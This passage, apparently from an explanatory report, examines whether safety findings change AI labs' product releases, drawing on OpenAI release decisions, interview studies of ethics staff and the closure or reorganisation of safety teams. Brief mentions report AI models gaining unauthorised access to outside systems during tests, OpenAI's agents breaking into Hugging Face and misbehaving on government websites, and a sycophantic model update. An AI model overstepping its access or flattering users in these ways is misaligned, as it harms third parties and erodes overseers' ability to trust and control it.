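Earlier harm is an equally plausible explanation. Both 2026 decisions to hold back followed incidents that had embarrassed the company, and in both cases its managers could picture exactly what might go wrong. In April 2025 they had a vague worry about a model that people liked. They changed their minds after two days of watching real users, although the testers' concern had been available before the launch. The two cases with the clearest evidence of restraint had both a relevant commitment and a recent incident, so they can't show which mattered more.

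OpenAI launched the April 2025 update even though it could easily have held it for a week, since it considered the update fairly subtle and hadn't planned to announce it. Yet it stopped GPT-6.1 Astra just before a conference, when a delay would seem harder. Perhaps small updates are risky because nobody thinks they are worth arguing about. Dropping GPT-6.1 Astra was also less disruptive than it looked, because customers could keep using GPT-6 Astra, which had come out less than a month before.

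Waiting can also benefit the company. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without the August pause. He expected that market pressure and the difficulty of checking a model's alignment from inside the company would determine how long such efforts lasted. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, saw the pause as a good sign and argued that labs should take as long as they need to meet a reasonable safety standard, rather than set the length of a delay in advance.

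A company also has more reason to wait for further evidence if it can't undo the release. OpenAI could replace the sycophantic update within about a day, but anyone could have copied and kept the open-weight model it planned to release in summer 2025. The company postponed that release for more safety tests, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, stressed that it could never take the model back, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Delays Release of Open-Source AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2025). Even when a company can withdraw a chatbot, doing so doesn't help people who have already acted on its bad advice.

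Companies facing similar dangers can disagree about whether to wait. Four days before OpenAI announced its two-week pause, Anthropic said that the safeguards in a 186-page report made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary. Its models had also gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests, after staff accidentally gave them an internet connection. Anthropic may have been right that its safeguards were better. It could also have been wrong without facing immediate consequences, since continuing usually just produces another model.

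### Why the cases don't give a success rate

Most findings never become public, so two launches that went ahead and three that companies stopped or restricted don't show how often findings change a release. If a tester reports that a model gives bad advice about insulin and an engineer fixes it that afternoon, the company has little reason to announce the fix. Outsiders learned of the fix to GPT-6.2 Astra because SecureBio published a summary.

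Failures can also stay hidden. Users noticed the sycophantic update because it behaved oddly in millions of ordinary conversations. They would be much less likely to notice that a model gave slightly worse medical advice to people who wrote poor English, even if someone on an assessment team had warned about it before launch.

Companies also have some choice about which acts of restraint to publicise. OpenAI announced the August slowdown itself and gave the story of the Astra finding to Axios first. It confirmed that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after a newspaper reported it, so it is hard to know when, or how fully, it would have explained the decision otherwise. A company that wants to look careful has good reason to describe a dramatic delay and leave out a launch where a manager told a worried researcher to stop raising the subject.

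Suppose testers at each of two companies raise 100 serious findings in a year. One company acts on 80 and the other on 20. If two successes and two failures become public at each company, both will appear to act on half of their testers' findings. More case studies wouldn't fix this if they became public in the same way. An outsider would need the full list of findings from a set of launches chosen in advance, including those where nothing seemed to go wrong.

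## Why findings often fail to change products

Outsiders have no list of the findings these teams raise, many of which never become public, but researchers have interviewed some of the staff who raise them. These staff often describe a product team that listens politely, agrees that the problem matters, and then releases the product much as planned.

### Four interview studies

*Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020) reports on interviews with 26 people who worked on responsible AI projects in industry, and on a workshop at a machine learning conference. The problems that came up most often were a lack of accountability, badly informed trade-offs with performance, and managers who acted only under outside pressure.

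Ali and colleagues studied the growth of in-house ethics jobs. They conducted 25 interviews, most with current or former ethics staff and four with people who worked in machine learning without that focus. They also spent about 40 hours in 2022 observing talks, conferences and webinars, which helped them learn how people in the field talk about ethics but did not let them directly observe product teams debating a launch.

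In *Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness*, Deng, Yildirim and colleagues (2023) studied how people in different jobs work together. They interviewed 17 people and held five workshops, with 23 participants from 17 companies overall. For *Minimum Viable Ethics*, Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) interviewed 26 professionals from eight companies in the United States between February and July 2023. Half of the professionals worked at social media firms and half at firms that mainly serve other businesses. Ahlawat and colleagues asked separately whether staff had managed to establish lasting procedures and whether those procedures changed any products.

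The four studies had about 100 participants in total, all volunteers, who may not be typical. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews, and many of those who declined cited confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers. When Deng and colleagues recruited for a second round of workshops, 42 people responded but only six new participants took part. The studies could overstate the problems, because frustrated staff have more reason to talk, or understate them, because staff with the most damaging stories may have the most to lose.

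A bigger problem is that the researchers recorded what staff believed, and none measured what happened to the products. Many of Ahlawat and colleagues' participants said they knew little about how product teams made final decisions. Several of the most vivid stories in that study also come from one applied scientist. The interviews are therefore better evidence of how findings fail to change products than of how often this happens.

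Ali and colleagues cite an earlier survey of people who audit algorithms, in which 80% said they had made recommendations that companies didn't carry out. This figure doesn't show how often companies ignore recommendations, because it counts an auditor with one ignored recommendation out of 50 the same as an auditor whose clients ignored everything.

### Reviews that change nothing

Ali and colleagues explain what they heard as decoupling, a sociological term for a gap between an organisation's stated policies and its practices or results. For example, a head teacher can announce a plan to improve teaching but isn't in the classroom to see whether teachers follow it.

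An AI company might promise fairness reviews and rarely hold them, or hold them all and still release products that are no fairer. Ali and colleagues think AI ethics is especially prone to this kind of failure because its results are hard to measure and the work is driven by outside pressure rather than by the company's main business of releasing new products.

Decoupling can happen even when everyone acts in good faith. Executives can sincerely want the reviews they set up to work, reviewers can do them well, and each product manager can have a sensible reason for not making the change this time. The concept is therefore more useful than ethics washing for understanding teams whose staff are clearly serious.

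### How a finding gets stuck

Ethics staff are rarely in charge of a product. The product manager controls the engineers' time and the money for fixes such as collecting better training data. Ahlawat and colleagues found that ethics staff had much more control over measuring problems than over fixing them. Measuring a problem doesn't disrupt anyone's work, but fixing it may delay the product or remove a feature, so ethics staff have to negotiate with a product manager who can refuse.

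One applied scientist joined the team for a major launch three months before release. The scientist was told to do their best, but also that "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." This happened even though the company had well-defined AI ethics guidelines and formal release procedures.

Staff without authority end up working with managers who welcome them. These tend to be managers already interested in ethics, so the most careless teams may get the least scrutiny. A director at a large technology company told Ali and colleagues that he had never needed to consult its fairness team, because launches had their own reviews and such issues rarely came up. Yet academics had repeatedly criticised the company, including his part of it, for racial bias in its algorithms.

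Ali and colleagues also wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology companies. Of the six who replied, a tiny sample, only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their company. Managers who don't know such a team exists can't ask it for advice.

Launch schedules make findings less likely to change products. Executives set dates partly to beat investors' expectations, and product teams plan their work two weeks to three months at a time. Product teams often bring in ethics staff only after engineers have trained the model. Using different training data, which would have been easy at the design stage, then means missing the launch date. Some teams keep their release dates secret from colleagues, which makes it hard to raise a problem early.

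The product team then looks for a repair that fits the remaining time. At one company in Ahlawat and colleagues' study, someone introduced a company-wide list of blocked words before public demonstrations of a new product, and it broke other systems. An applied scientist in the study thought product teams would choose quick repairs like this nine times out of ten when responsible AI staff weren't involved. The underlying fault stays in the model and may come back in the next product.

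Managers also reward people for meeting targets, and those targets leave out many harms. Companies often choose a main measure of success, called a North Star metric, such as revenue or monthly users. An engineer whose promotion depends on that number takes a personal risk by spending a month on something else.

A target can also hide a harm that it includes. Suppose a speech recognition system is right 97% of the time for nine-tenths of its users and 77% of the time for the other tenth, who have a different accent. Its overall accuracy is 95%, which sounds good. If engineers raised the smaller group's accuracy to 87% but everyone else's fell by two points, overall accuracy would drop to 94.2%. The product team would record a loss even though the system worked much better for the people it had served worst.

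Ethics staff try to solve this by inventing metrics, but engineers then ask what score they have to reach. One of Ali and colleagues' participants described engineers asking whether the threshold was 80% or 85%. Often no law or standard gives an answer, because the question is partly about what fairness means. Many product teams also assume that any change made for fairness will make their model less accurate. A participant who worked in trust and safety said he often heard this worry but hadn't found it true in practice.

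Harms that haven't happened yet are even harder to put in financial terms. A product manager choosing between a new feature and a safeguard may have a revenue forecast for the feature but only a description of what might go wrong without the safeguard. An intern at a company that depended on user engagement had to prove that the company would lose more money by leaving its AI products alone than by slowing them down, but he never saw strong enough evidence while he was there. Staff who do prevent a harm have little to show for it, so their budget is difficult to defend the following year.

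All this makes a sympathetic executive very valuable. She can pay for a new dataset, add staff and overrule a product manager who wants to launch without a fix. But the team depends on her staying in her job and on the company having money to spare. Several people interviewed by Ahlawat and colleagues lost their jobs before or after their interviews. At one company, a senior full-time ethics employee had lost their job, and a volunteer was informally continuing some of the work.

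Reorganisations have a similar effect even when nobody leaves. Staff who can't order a change rely on people they know to tell them about new products and speak to the right engineer on their behalf. When a company rearranges its teams, they have to build these relationships again. The intern had three bosses in three months and couldn't find out which projects others had already tried.

People who persist take on some of the risk that the company has avoided. Another of Ali and colleagues' participants had started the AI ethics work at one company. He left because he expected to have to tell a team to stop a launch, without the seniority or protection to do it safely. Staff from marginalised groups said this pressure was often greater for them.

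### Getting around the obstacles

Ethics staff have found several ways to be useful without authority. Many teach product teams through workshops, documents and case studies of past failures. Deng and colleagues call this "bridging", because it connects people who use different words and methods for the same problem. For example, a lawyer, a designer and a data scientist may agree that a product should be fair but each test for something different.

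One participant in Ali and colleagues' study very rarely uses the words "fairness" and "ethics" with product teams, and tells them she is there to help them make a better product. Teaching colleagues takes time, and companies often don't count it as part of the job. A machine learning engineer in Deng and colleagues' study used spare time to write learning materials for teammates.

Another tactic is to attach new checks to an existing process, which Deng and colleagues call "piggybacking". If every product must pass a privacy assessment, adding questions about discrimination to it is easier than persuading executives to create a second assessment. Staff at other companies added fairness measures to the software that engineers already used to compare two versions of a product. Engineers then see how a change affects fairness alongside how it affects revenue, without having to ask.

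Participants worried that piggybacking on processes such as privacy review might compromise the work. A privacy form is designed to find out what data a product collects, and may leave little room to ask whether to build the product at all. Ali and colleagues heard several examples where the right answer was not to use AI for a feature, a conclusion no one would reach from the metrics in a testing tool. One of Ahlawat and colleagues' participants also pointed out that no one has to act on a metric just because it is included.

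At some companies, ethics staff began by going from team to team asking people to take part in reviews, and executives later made the reviews a condition of release. Product teams then had to think about harms in advance because they knew a review was coming. The mandatory reviews gave ethics staff more power in negotiations, but product teams still resisted decisions about what they saw as their own products.

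Ethics staff who want a particular change mostly argue from the law or from product quality. The legal argument was the most effective one reported in Ahlawat and colleagues' interviews. One participant said that a single lawyer who calls something a legal requirement can override any amount of executive disagreement. Regulation turns a vague harm into a possible lawsuit that would cost the company money, and lawyers have the authority that ethics staff lack.

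But the law can leave companies a lot of freedom to decide what it requires. Ahlawat and colleagues give the example of the European Union's data protection regulation, which allows a company to process personal data for its "legitimate interests" but does little to define them. Company lawyers and compliance staff are the first to interpret the phrase. If AI laws are equally vague, a team that makes a legal argument may get a review and some paperwork but no change to the product.

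The quality argument works because every product manager wants a better product. Customers dislike a chatbot that invents facts or insults them, so staff can present both problems as product defects rather than ethical failings. Some participants made this argument as a tactic, while others believed that ethical AI simply means AI that works well for each user.

A scandal can briefly achieve more than argument. Companies gave ethics staff unusual freedom to change products during elections or after bad publicity. During one such period, an engineer built a tool for distinguishing types of sensitive content, which later led to a broader project. People inside the companies already knew about some of the problems that caused bad publicity for generative AI products, but nobody had made fixing them a priority.

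Ahlawat and colleagues call the result "minimum viable ethics", a play on "minimum viable product", the simplest version of a product that a company can release. Staff win the changes that a lawyer, a paying customer or a journalist would demand, and learn not to ask for much else. That minimum still includes valuable work, such as reducing discrimination in how a platform delivers advertisements. But the size of a harm to society has little to do with whether it is illegal or annoys customers.

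### Local news on a social network

An engineer in Ahlawat and colleagues' study wanted a social media platform to show people better content about their local communities, to encourage them to take part in civic life. The product team was sceptical because this "little sliver of content" wouldn't affect its main goals.

The usual arguments didn't help. A platform breaks no law by showing people celebrity gossip instead of a report on their town council, so the engineer couldn't ask a lawyer to insist on a change. Users were unlikely to complain about the quality of the product, because few would notice that they had missed news of a council meeting. Newspapers were also unlikely to turn it into a scandal.

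A hypothetical example shows how weak the business case would be. Suppose the platform has 100 million users, and better local content would lead a million of them to spend 5% more time there. Total time on the platform would rise by 0.05%, which the company might not be able to detect among ordinary daily changes. If the same engineers could raise total time by 1% by improving video recommendations, a product manager with a target for time spent would choose the videos, because the gain would be 20 times as large.

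The local content would mostly benefit towns, because voters would be better informed and councillors would know that people were watching. The platform's data doesn't measure either effect. The engineer could have argued that civic content was worth having even if it hurt the company somewhat, but ethics staff had learned to avoid that kind of argument.

Relying on business arguments can even make things worse. The same engineer described executives who wanted to reduce all civic and political content to make the platform more entertaining. This might have looked like an improvement if measured by complaints or bad publicity. An integrity team had to point out that some of the content was good for society.

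### Testimony from Anthropic and OpenAI

All four studies finished their interviews before OpenAI and Anthropic had frontier safety frameworks, and the researchers mostly concealed their participants' employers. Probably few or none of the participants worked at those two companies. Evidence about the labs themselves comes mainly from journalists and former employees.

Anthropic's Societal Impacts team wanted more influence over the company's products, including its programming tool, Claude Code. But the team had fewer of the problems that participants described in the interview studies, since it had a lot of freedom and could publish unflattering results. Public relations staff stayed with Field throughout her visit to the office, so the team's praise for Anthropic's leaders is weaker evidence than its wish for more influence, which it had less reason to mention.

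The team's findings did sometimes lead to changes. After the team helped discover the network of spam bots, Anthropic improved its detection of coordinated misuse. In an earlier project with a nonprofit, about 1,000 randomly chosen Americans proposed and debated rules for a chatbot. Anthropic compared their rules with its own and made some changes.

The spam finding fits the pattern in the interviews, because it helped the safeguards staff do what they already wanted to do. The usage study of people who let Claude make moral judgements for them would be a harder test of whether a finding can change a product. Users rated those conversations higher than average, so customer satisfaction would be a reason to leave Claude as it was.

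David Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI, helped draft its Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches, according to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). In an essay for The Atlantic on 3 October 2026, he wrote that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without taking the care he thinks it needs to.

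Robinson objected especially to iterative deployment, OpenAI's practice of releasing systems and strengthening safeguards when problems emerge. He argued that failures are inevitable under this approach and that the stakes rise as the technology becomes more capable. He didn't blame his former colleagues. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) quotes him calling them smart and hard-working people who try to make good choices. Ali and colleagues heard something similar from ethics staff, who mostly found product teams agreeable but still struggled to get changes made before a launch.

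OpenAI replied, in part, that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. It had done both in the previous two months. But the reply doesn't fully answer the complaint, because a company can stop a release over an alarming test result and still give its staff too little time to follow up on less dramatic ones.

Robinson's account is also limited evidence, because people who resign in protest are unlikely to be typical of the staff, and news reports describe his complaint as more about the company's culture than about a particular warning that managers ignored. He worked on severe risks from frontier models, for which OpenAI has formal procedures. If he is right that launches leave too little time even for those risks, findings about loneliness or discrimination are unlikely to get more time.

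Several of the ethics staff in Ahlawat and colleagues' study thought it was impossible to prevent every problem in a new technology, and that companies needed to learn from how people used it after release. One agreed with a company's decision to market a product as experimental, since users would then expect mistakes. This is reasonable when the mistake is a chatbot writing a bad poem, but less so when it harms people who never chose to use the product, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

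Robinson wants releases to have several independent layers of protection and slow, careful planning (Chen, 2026, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*). He also argues that new laws alone wouldn't be enough (The News International, 2026, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*). Participants in the interview studies were more hopeful about regulation, perhaps because regulation was the argument that had worked best for them. Both views could be right, because a law can force a company to do a test, but people rushing towards a launch may still do it badly.

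### The case for letting product managers decide

Many of Ahlawat and colleagues' participants didn't want the final say. They thought their job was to give product teams accurate information, and that they lacked the background to make the decision. The applied scientist whose findings weren't supposed to matter was frustrated by the compromises product teams made for speed, but still thought product managers should decide, because a model also has to be useful and affordable.

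There is a good case for giving product managers the final say. A product manager hears from engineers, customers, lawyers and ethics staff, and is responsible for the whole product, while an ethics specialist may see only the harm she studies. If she could block a chatbot from discussing medicines, she would prevent some bad advice, but she might not hear from people who can't afford a doctor and found the chatbot helpful. Someone who can say no but isn't responsible for the effects of delay will probably say it too often. Ethics specialists also disagree with one another, and it isn't obvious why one company's specialists should settle a moral question for millions of users.

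The weakness in this argument is that product managers aren't neutral judges. Their companies reward them for launching on time and meeting targets, while other people bear much of the harm. At one generative AI product, ethics staff wanted to restrict certain sensitive requests and responses because of possible misuse. The product team refused because it considered the feature exciting and important to sell, but it accepted stricter limits elsewhere. That may have been a fair compromise, but the team that wanted to sell the feature also decided how much its risks mattered.

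Participants in Rakova and colleagues' workshop recommended letting people at several levels of a company veto a product. A narrower rule would keep more of the product manager's advantages by letting her decide most trade-offs, such as whether a chatbot should be more cautious or more helpful, while having her refer serious harms to an executive whose pay doesn't depend on the launch. The company would need to agree on which harms are serious before anyone has a product to defend, and that would be the hard part.

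Companies could also check how well product managers use their power to approve updates. Ahlawat and colleagues suggest counting how often a product team approves an update that exceeds the limit on a bias metric. If managers approved 3 of 100 such updates, the ethics staff could look into those 3. If they approved 95, the company would have good reason to let someone else decide.

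## What happens when teams are moved, merged or closed

Since 2022, several large technology companies have closed or reorganised teams that could have tracked how often product managers override a bias limit. This tracking requires staff who stay long enough to keep count. Closing a team can end its work, while moving or merging it may preserve the work but can change which models the researchers see, who judges their performance and who hears their warnings.

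### Nine teams, 2022 to 2026

| Team | Remit | Size | Lifespan | Where the work went |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, machine-learning ethics | Bias and other harms in Twitter's own algorithms | Under 20 | Early 2021 to November 2022 | No known successor |
| Microsoft, Ethics and Society | Helping product designers apply the company's AI principles | About 30 in 2020, about 7 at the end | By 2020 to March 2023 | Product groups and the Office of Responsible AI |
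| Meta, Responsible AI | Bias and other harms in Meta's AI | Unclear | 2019 to November 2023 | Mostly generative AI products, partly AI infrastructure |
| Google, Responsible Innovation | Reviewing projects against Google's AI principles | Small | 2018 to a restructuring in early 2024 | Google said it would continue, without details |
| OpenAI, Superalignment | Controlling AI much smarter than people | Unclear | July 2023 to May 2024 | Other research teams |
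| OpenAI, AGI Readiness | How prepared OpenAI and the world were for AGI | Unclear | Closed October 2024 | Various teams |
| OpenAI, Mission Alignment | Promoting OpenAI's mission that AGI should benefit everyone | 7 | September 2024 to early 2026 | Various teams |
| OpenAI, Preparedness | Catastrophic risks from frontier models | Unclear | October 2023 to July 2026, though OpenAI denies closing it | Senior specialists in existing teams |
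| Google DeepMind, responsibility team | Tests for weapons risks, and chatbots' psychological effects | About 90 | Due to move in September 2026 | Google's global affairs department |

The table includes only teams that closed or changed hands, so it can't show how long such teams usually last. Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI has existed since 2019 and Anthropic's Societal Impacts team since about 2021, but Superalignment lasted ten months and Mission Alignment about 16. A team that lasts no longer than that could barely finish a study that follows chatbot users for a year.

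Twitter's team had some influence, but that did not protect it when a new owner cut costs. In 2021 the team found that the company's photo-cropping software favoured white faces over Black ones and women over men, and Twitter largely stopped using it. In November 2022, about a week after buying the company, Elon Musk laid off roughly half its staff, including all but one member of the team.

Microsoft closed its Ethics and Society team in two steps. In October 2022 it moved most of the staff elsewhere in the company. John Montgomery, a vice-president, told the team that Microsoft's leaders wanted to get OpenAI's newest models to customers very quickly, according to a recording obtained by reporters. He also said the team was evolving rather than going away, because product groups would do more of the work themselves. Microsoft cut the remaining staff five months later.

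The company pointed out that it still had its Office of Responsible AI and staff in the product groups. But former members of the team said their job had been to show designers how to apply the office's principles, which many designers found hard to do alone. A company can therefore keep its rules and most of its people but lose the group that helped those people apply the rules.

At Meta, moving staff into product groups may have been less of a loss. The Responsible AI team reportedly had little autonomy and had to negotiate at length before it could act on its ideas. Some of its members may have had more influence working alongside the engineers. Meta said those who moved would keep supporting responsible AI work across the company.

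OpenAI closed Superalignment when both its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, took charge of alignment research and then left for Anthropic within three months. When AGI Readiness closed, its former economics group moved under OpenAI's new chief economist. A year later, staff in that part of the company complained that they couldn't publish freely.

Mission Alignment's history is similar. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that all seven employees had moved to other teams and that their leader, Joshua Achiam, would become "chief futurist". By August 2026 Achiam had left the company too, according to The Next Web. OpenAI could say after each closure that the work was continuing elsewhere, but once the team's former leader has gone, nobody may be responsible for checking that it still is.

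### OpenAI's changes in July and August 2026

OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese in July, the second time in less than two years that they had begun reporting to a research leader, according to Stan. Johannes Heidecke, who had run safety systems since 2024, left as the change took place. He had joined OpenAI as a safety analyst in 2021 and had worked both on training models to behave well and on testing them for dangerous capabilities.

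About three weeks later, at the end of July, OpenAI disbanded the Preparedness team, according to the Financial Times. The company reportedly described the change as "streamlining" (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*). After OpenAI denied the report, The Next Web added the denial to its article and admitted that it should have asked the company for comment before publishing. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

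Both sides agree that specialists in existing teams are now responsible for the work. OpenAI says these specialists report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety, which doesn't contradict the newspaper's account. Dylan Scandinaro, whom OpenAI had hired from Anthropic in February to run Preparedness, led the team for about five months. He stayed at the company but moved to a narrower subject, the implications of AI that improves itself.

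The dispute is largely over what "disbanded" means. A team can keep its name after losing its leader, budget and regular meetings, or lose its name while the same people go on comparing their results every week. OpenAI could clear up most of the dispute by saying who leads Preparedness now, whether its members still work together, and who decides when two specialists disagree.

OpenAI made its finding on Astra's cyber capabilities about a week after its Preparedness team was reportedly split up. The Next Web pointed out that Preparedness existed to make this kind of judgement, but added that the timing doesn't prove a connection.

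The Astra decision is weak evidence that the work survived, because an assessment made a week after a reorganisation relies on the old team's staff, tests and thresholds. It would be stronger evidence if the specialists spotted a new kind of danger in 2027 and built a good test for it, because they couldn't inherit that from the old team.

OpenAI had commercial reasons to simplify its structure. It was preparing to list its shares, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff to spend less time on "side quests" and concentrate on ChatGPT. The company also closed Sora, its video app. None of this shows that Altman regarded safety as a side quest, and OpenAI kept its specialists. But the Financial Times reported that repeated reshuffles had frustrated staff, which could lead experienced people to leave even if the company never cuts a safety job.

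### Google's responsibility team

The Wall Street Journal reported in late August 2026 that Google would move DeepMind's AI responsibility team into global affairs, the department that handles lobbying and public policy. The reporter, Erin Woo, had seen the internal email announcing the change, according to Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026). DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) dated the move to early September and described it as part of a wider reorganisation.

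The team had about 90 people, ten times as many as Anthropic's Societal Impacts team had in December 2025. It tested Google's models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and studied how chatbots affect users psychologically, two kinds of work that other labs often separate. A change in its position could therefore affect what Google learns about both present and catastrophic harms.

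Staff told their managers that the move would make them less independent and give them a narrower view of what the Gemini teams were building. Some asked to join research groups that were staying in DeepMind, but managers turned them down. DIGITIMES also reported internal worries that the team would find it harder to identify cybersecurity threats in new models.

Google answered that bringing its responsibility teams closer together would help them shape safety across its models and products. This is plausible for some problems. If one group tests Gemini for harmful advice and another studies complaints about the Gemini app, a shared manager can make sure they exchange results. Many Google products use the same model, and a researcher who works only with the model's builders may learn little about the products' users.

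In 2024, however, Google had moved teams in the opposite direction. In *Building for our AI future*, Pichai told employees that the company was moving responsible AI teams from its research division to DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". He moved other responsibility teams to a central trust and safety group, so he was already trying to keep responsibility teams close both to the model builders and to one another. The 2026 plan brings the responsibility teams closer together but moves them somewhat further from the builders.

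Google's global affairs department had housed a similar team before. In early 2024, the Responsible Innovation team lost its leader and was restructured while it was in the department's compliance office, according to OODA Loop's *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*. A spokesperson said the work would continue in a stronger form but declined to give details. Some employees doubted that Google could keep its promises on responsible AI. The new team is much larger, so it may do better, but Google hasn't explained what it would do differently.

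There is a fair case for placing the researchers in global affairs. Its managers don't run Gemini, so they should have less to lose from a late launch than DeepMind's managers do. They also hear directly from governments and can warn researchers about regulators' concerns, such as teenagers' use of chatbots. But a lobbying department has its own interest in the results. If the researchers found that long conversations with Gemini made lonely teenagers lonelier, they would report this to executives whose colleagues might be arguing against a law on that subject. Anthropic made the opposite choice in March, when it separated its Institute from its policy department.

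Staying in DeepMind wouldn't have kept the team's old protections intact either. Earlier in August, Demis Hassabis had given up the daily running of the lab to become its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, a change he and Pichai announced to staff in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who reports to Pichai, took over and is responsible for Gemini's development, frontier research and the Gemini app. Three DeepMind engineers told Fortune (2026) that the lab was losing some of its independence from Google, and one of them called it a small step in a continuing trend.

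A responsibility team inside DeepMind would therefore have worked under an executive whose main task was to improve Gemini and get it to users. The staff's complaint about access looks stronger than their complaint about independence, because both departments have a conflict of interest but only DeepMind builds the models.

Little is publicly known about how the team has done since September. AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that on 30 September Google said it would withhold Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model, from the public for the time being. So Google could still restrict a major release a few weeks after the planned move. But nobody outside the company knows whether the responsibility team supplied the evidence for that decision or, if it did, whether it was still in DeepMind at the time.

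### Departures and dismissals

Leike left OpenAI in May 2024 because he thought the company was putting "shiny products" ahead of safety. He also complained that his team had struggled to get enough computing power, which suggests that OpenAI's promise of a fifth of its computing power was less useful than it sounded. Altman thanked him, agreed that the company had a lot more to do, and said it was committed to doing it. Leike went on to lead similar work at another AI lab, Anthropic.

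Brundage's reasons for leaving that October were milder. In the essay announcing his departure, he said he wanted more freedom to publish and to be less biased when he wrote about AI policy. He also thought that neither OpenAI, nor any other leading lab, nor the world was ready for AGI. OpenAI said it supported his decision and expected to learn from his independent work. He and the company seem to have parted on good terms, although his wish to publish more freely is a criticism of working there.

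In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reported both sides' explanations. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It denied firing them for raising safety concerns or speaking out, and didn't say publicly what information was involved.

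Korbak said his managers told him he was dismissed because of how he had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said that talking to METR was his job and that the company gave him no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping advanced AI possible to monitor. The researchers wrote in an open letter that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believed that OpenAI had dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

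These statements don't show who is right. A lab that handles information about cyberattacks has good reason to punish careless sharing, and a researcher can care deeply about safety and still break a sensible rule. But a company could also use a vague rule on sensitive information to get rid of someone who had told an investigator more than it wanted. An independent reviewer with access to the messages and the policy could probably settle the question fairly quickly.

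The effect on other staff depends only partly on the answer. The three researchers feared that OpenAI's statements about the dismissals, inside and outside the company, had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly. If employees don't know which of Korbak's messages were not allowed, the cautious ones will tell outside evaluators less than they are allowed to. California's SB 53 gives them limited help because it doesn't protect reports to private evaluators such as METR. OpenAI could reduce the problem by publishing an example of what its staff may and may not share with an evaluator.

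Departures are poor evidence of a safety problem when people leave for many different reasons. Twelve executives left OpenAI between January and mid-August 2026, according to a Business Insider count cited by The Next Web, and several of the senior people who gave up their posts that summer had worked on sales, finance or products. One stepped down because of illness. Leike's public complaint, the dismissals and David Robinson's resignation in October are more informative than the total, because the people involved said what they thought was wrong.

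### Does putting analysts beside engineers work?

Integration helps most when a problem is easy to fix early, as with the chatbot that encouraged users who had stopped taking their medication. But specialists who work separately can miss a danger that spans their fields. Suppose a biologist concludes that a model can explain how to make a pathogen but can't obtain the materials. A security expert on another team finds that the same model can break into a supplier's ordering system, but sees nothing there worth stealing. Both could reasonably report a manageable risk. Someone who read the two reports together would ask whether the model could order the materials itself.

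At OpenAI, Jain could read all the results together, since all the specialists report to her, and under company rules, test results also go to the Safety Advisory Group. It is therefore a slight exaggeration to say that nobody has the whole picture. But Jain also runs a department, and the advisory group's members have other jobs. A central team could look for dangerous combinations full-time, and its members would understand one another's tests well enough to find them.

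Integration can also weaken a researcher's standing to object. The head of a separate team can tell the chief executive that her team opposes a launch, and the minutes will record it. A biologist in a model-building group speaks only for herself, and her manager may tell others that her objection was a difference of opinion the group has settled. Reporting to a head of safety helps only if that person hears the original objection and is willing to repeat it.

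The Next Web proposed testing OpenAI's new structure by whether the company would announce its next pause or someone else would discover it. The result was mixed. OpenAI itself disclosed its agents' misbehaviour on government websites, but a newspaper broke the news that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. The test also measures openness better than it measures the standing of people who ask for pauses. A company could announce every pause but ignore most requests for one, or it could stop a launch because a junior biologist objected and never disclose it.

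Google's move needs a different defence, because it takes analysts away from the engineers. Staff who wanted to stay in DeepMind were in effect arguing, against their own company, that analysts should work near engineers. Microsoft has now defended spreading specialists out, OpenAI has defended putting them near model builders, and Google has defended gathering them together elsewhere. Each choice may have suited its circumstances, but executives can justify almost any reorganisation, so outsiders will learn more from what the staff can still do afterwards than from the reasons given.

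Evaluations are the easiest work to check. OpenAI published catastrophic-risk results for GPT-6 Astra in September and for GPT-6.2 in November, so that work continued after Preparedness was split up. Before the move, Google DeepMind revised its Frontier Safety Framework every seven to nine months, and it lists versions from May 2024, February 2025, September 2025 and April 2026. At that pace, the next version would appear between November 2026 and January 2027, and a long delay would be a small warning sign.

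Companies have strong reasons to keep running tests that the law or their own frameworks require, so optional work is more likely to be cut back. At Google, whether the team keeps publishing studies of chatbots' psychological effects, including unflattering ones, would reveal more than whether Gemini's next safety report has a chapter on biological weapons.

The number of staff retained after a reorganisation can be a misleading measure of how much assessment work continues. If a company breaks up a team of 20 and moves everyone into product groups, all 20 may still work there a year later, but only six may spend most of their time on assessment because the others have gradually taken on ordinary engineering. The company could truthfully report that it kept everyone, even though 70% of the team no longer spend most of their time on assessment. More useful measures would be the time staff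 spend on assessment six months and a year after the reorganisation, and the number of experienced specialists who have left.

A company should also be able to name the person who decides whether a risk is acceptable, and the person who can object. In its August statement, OpenAI listed its specialists' subjects but not their names. If Google's responsibility team is now in global affairs, someone has to bring its findings to the Launch Review forum, which Google (2026) places in DeepMind. It would help to know whether the team has a seat there, and whether its objections go into the record or reach the forum only in someone else's summary.

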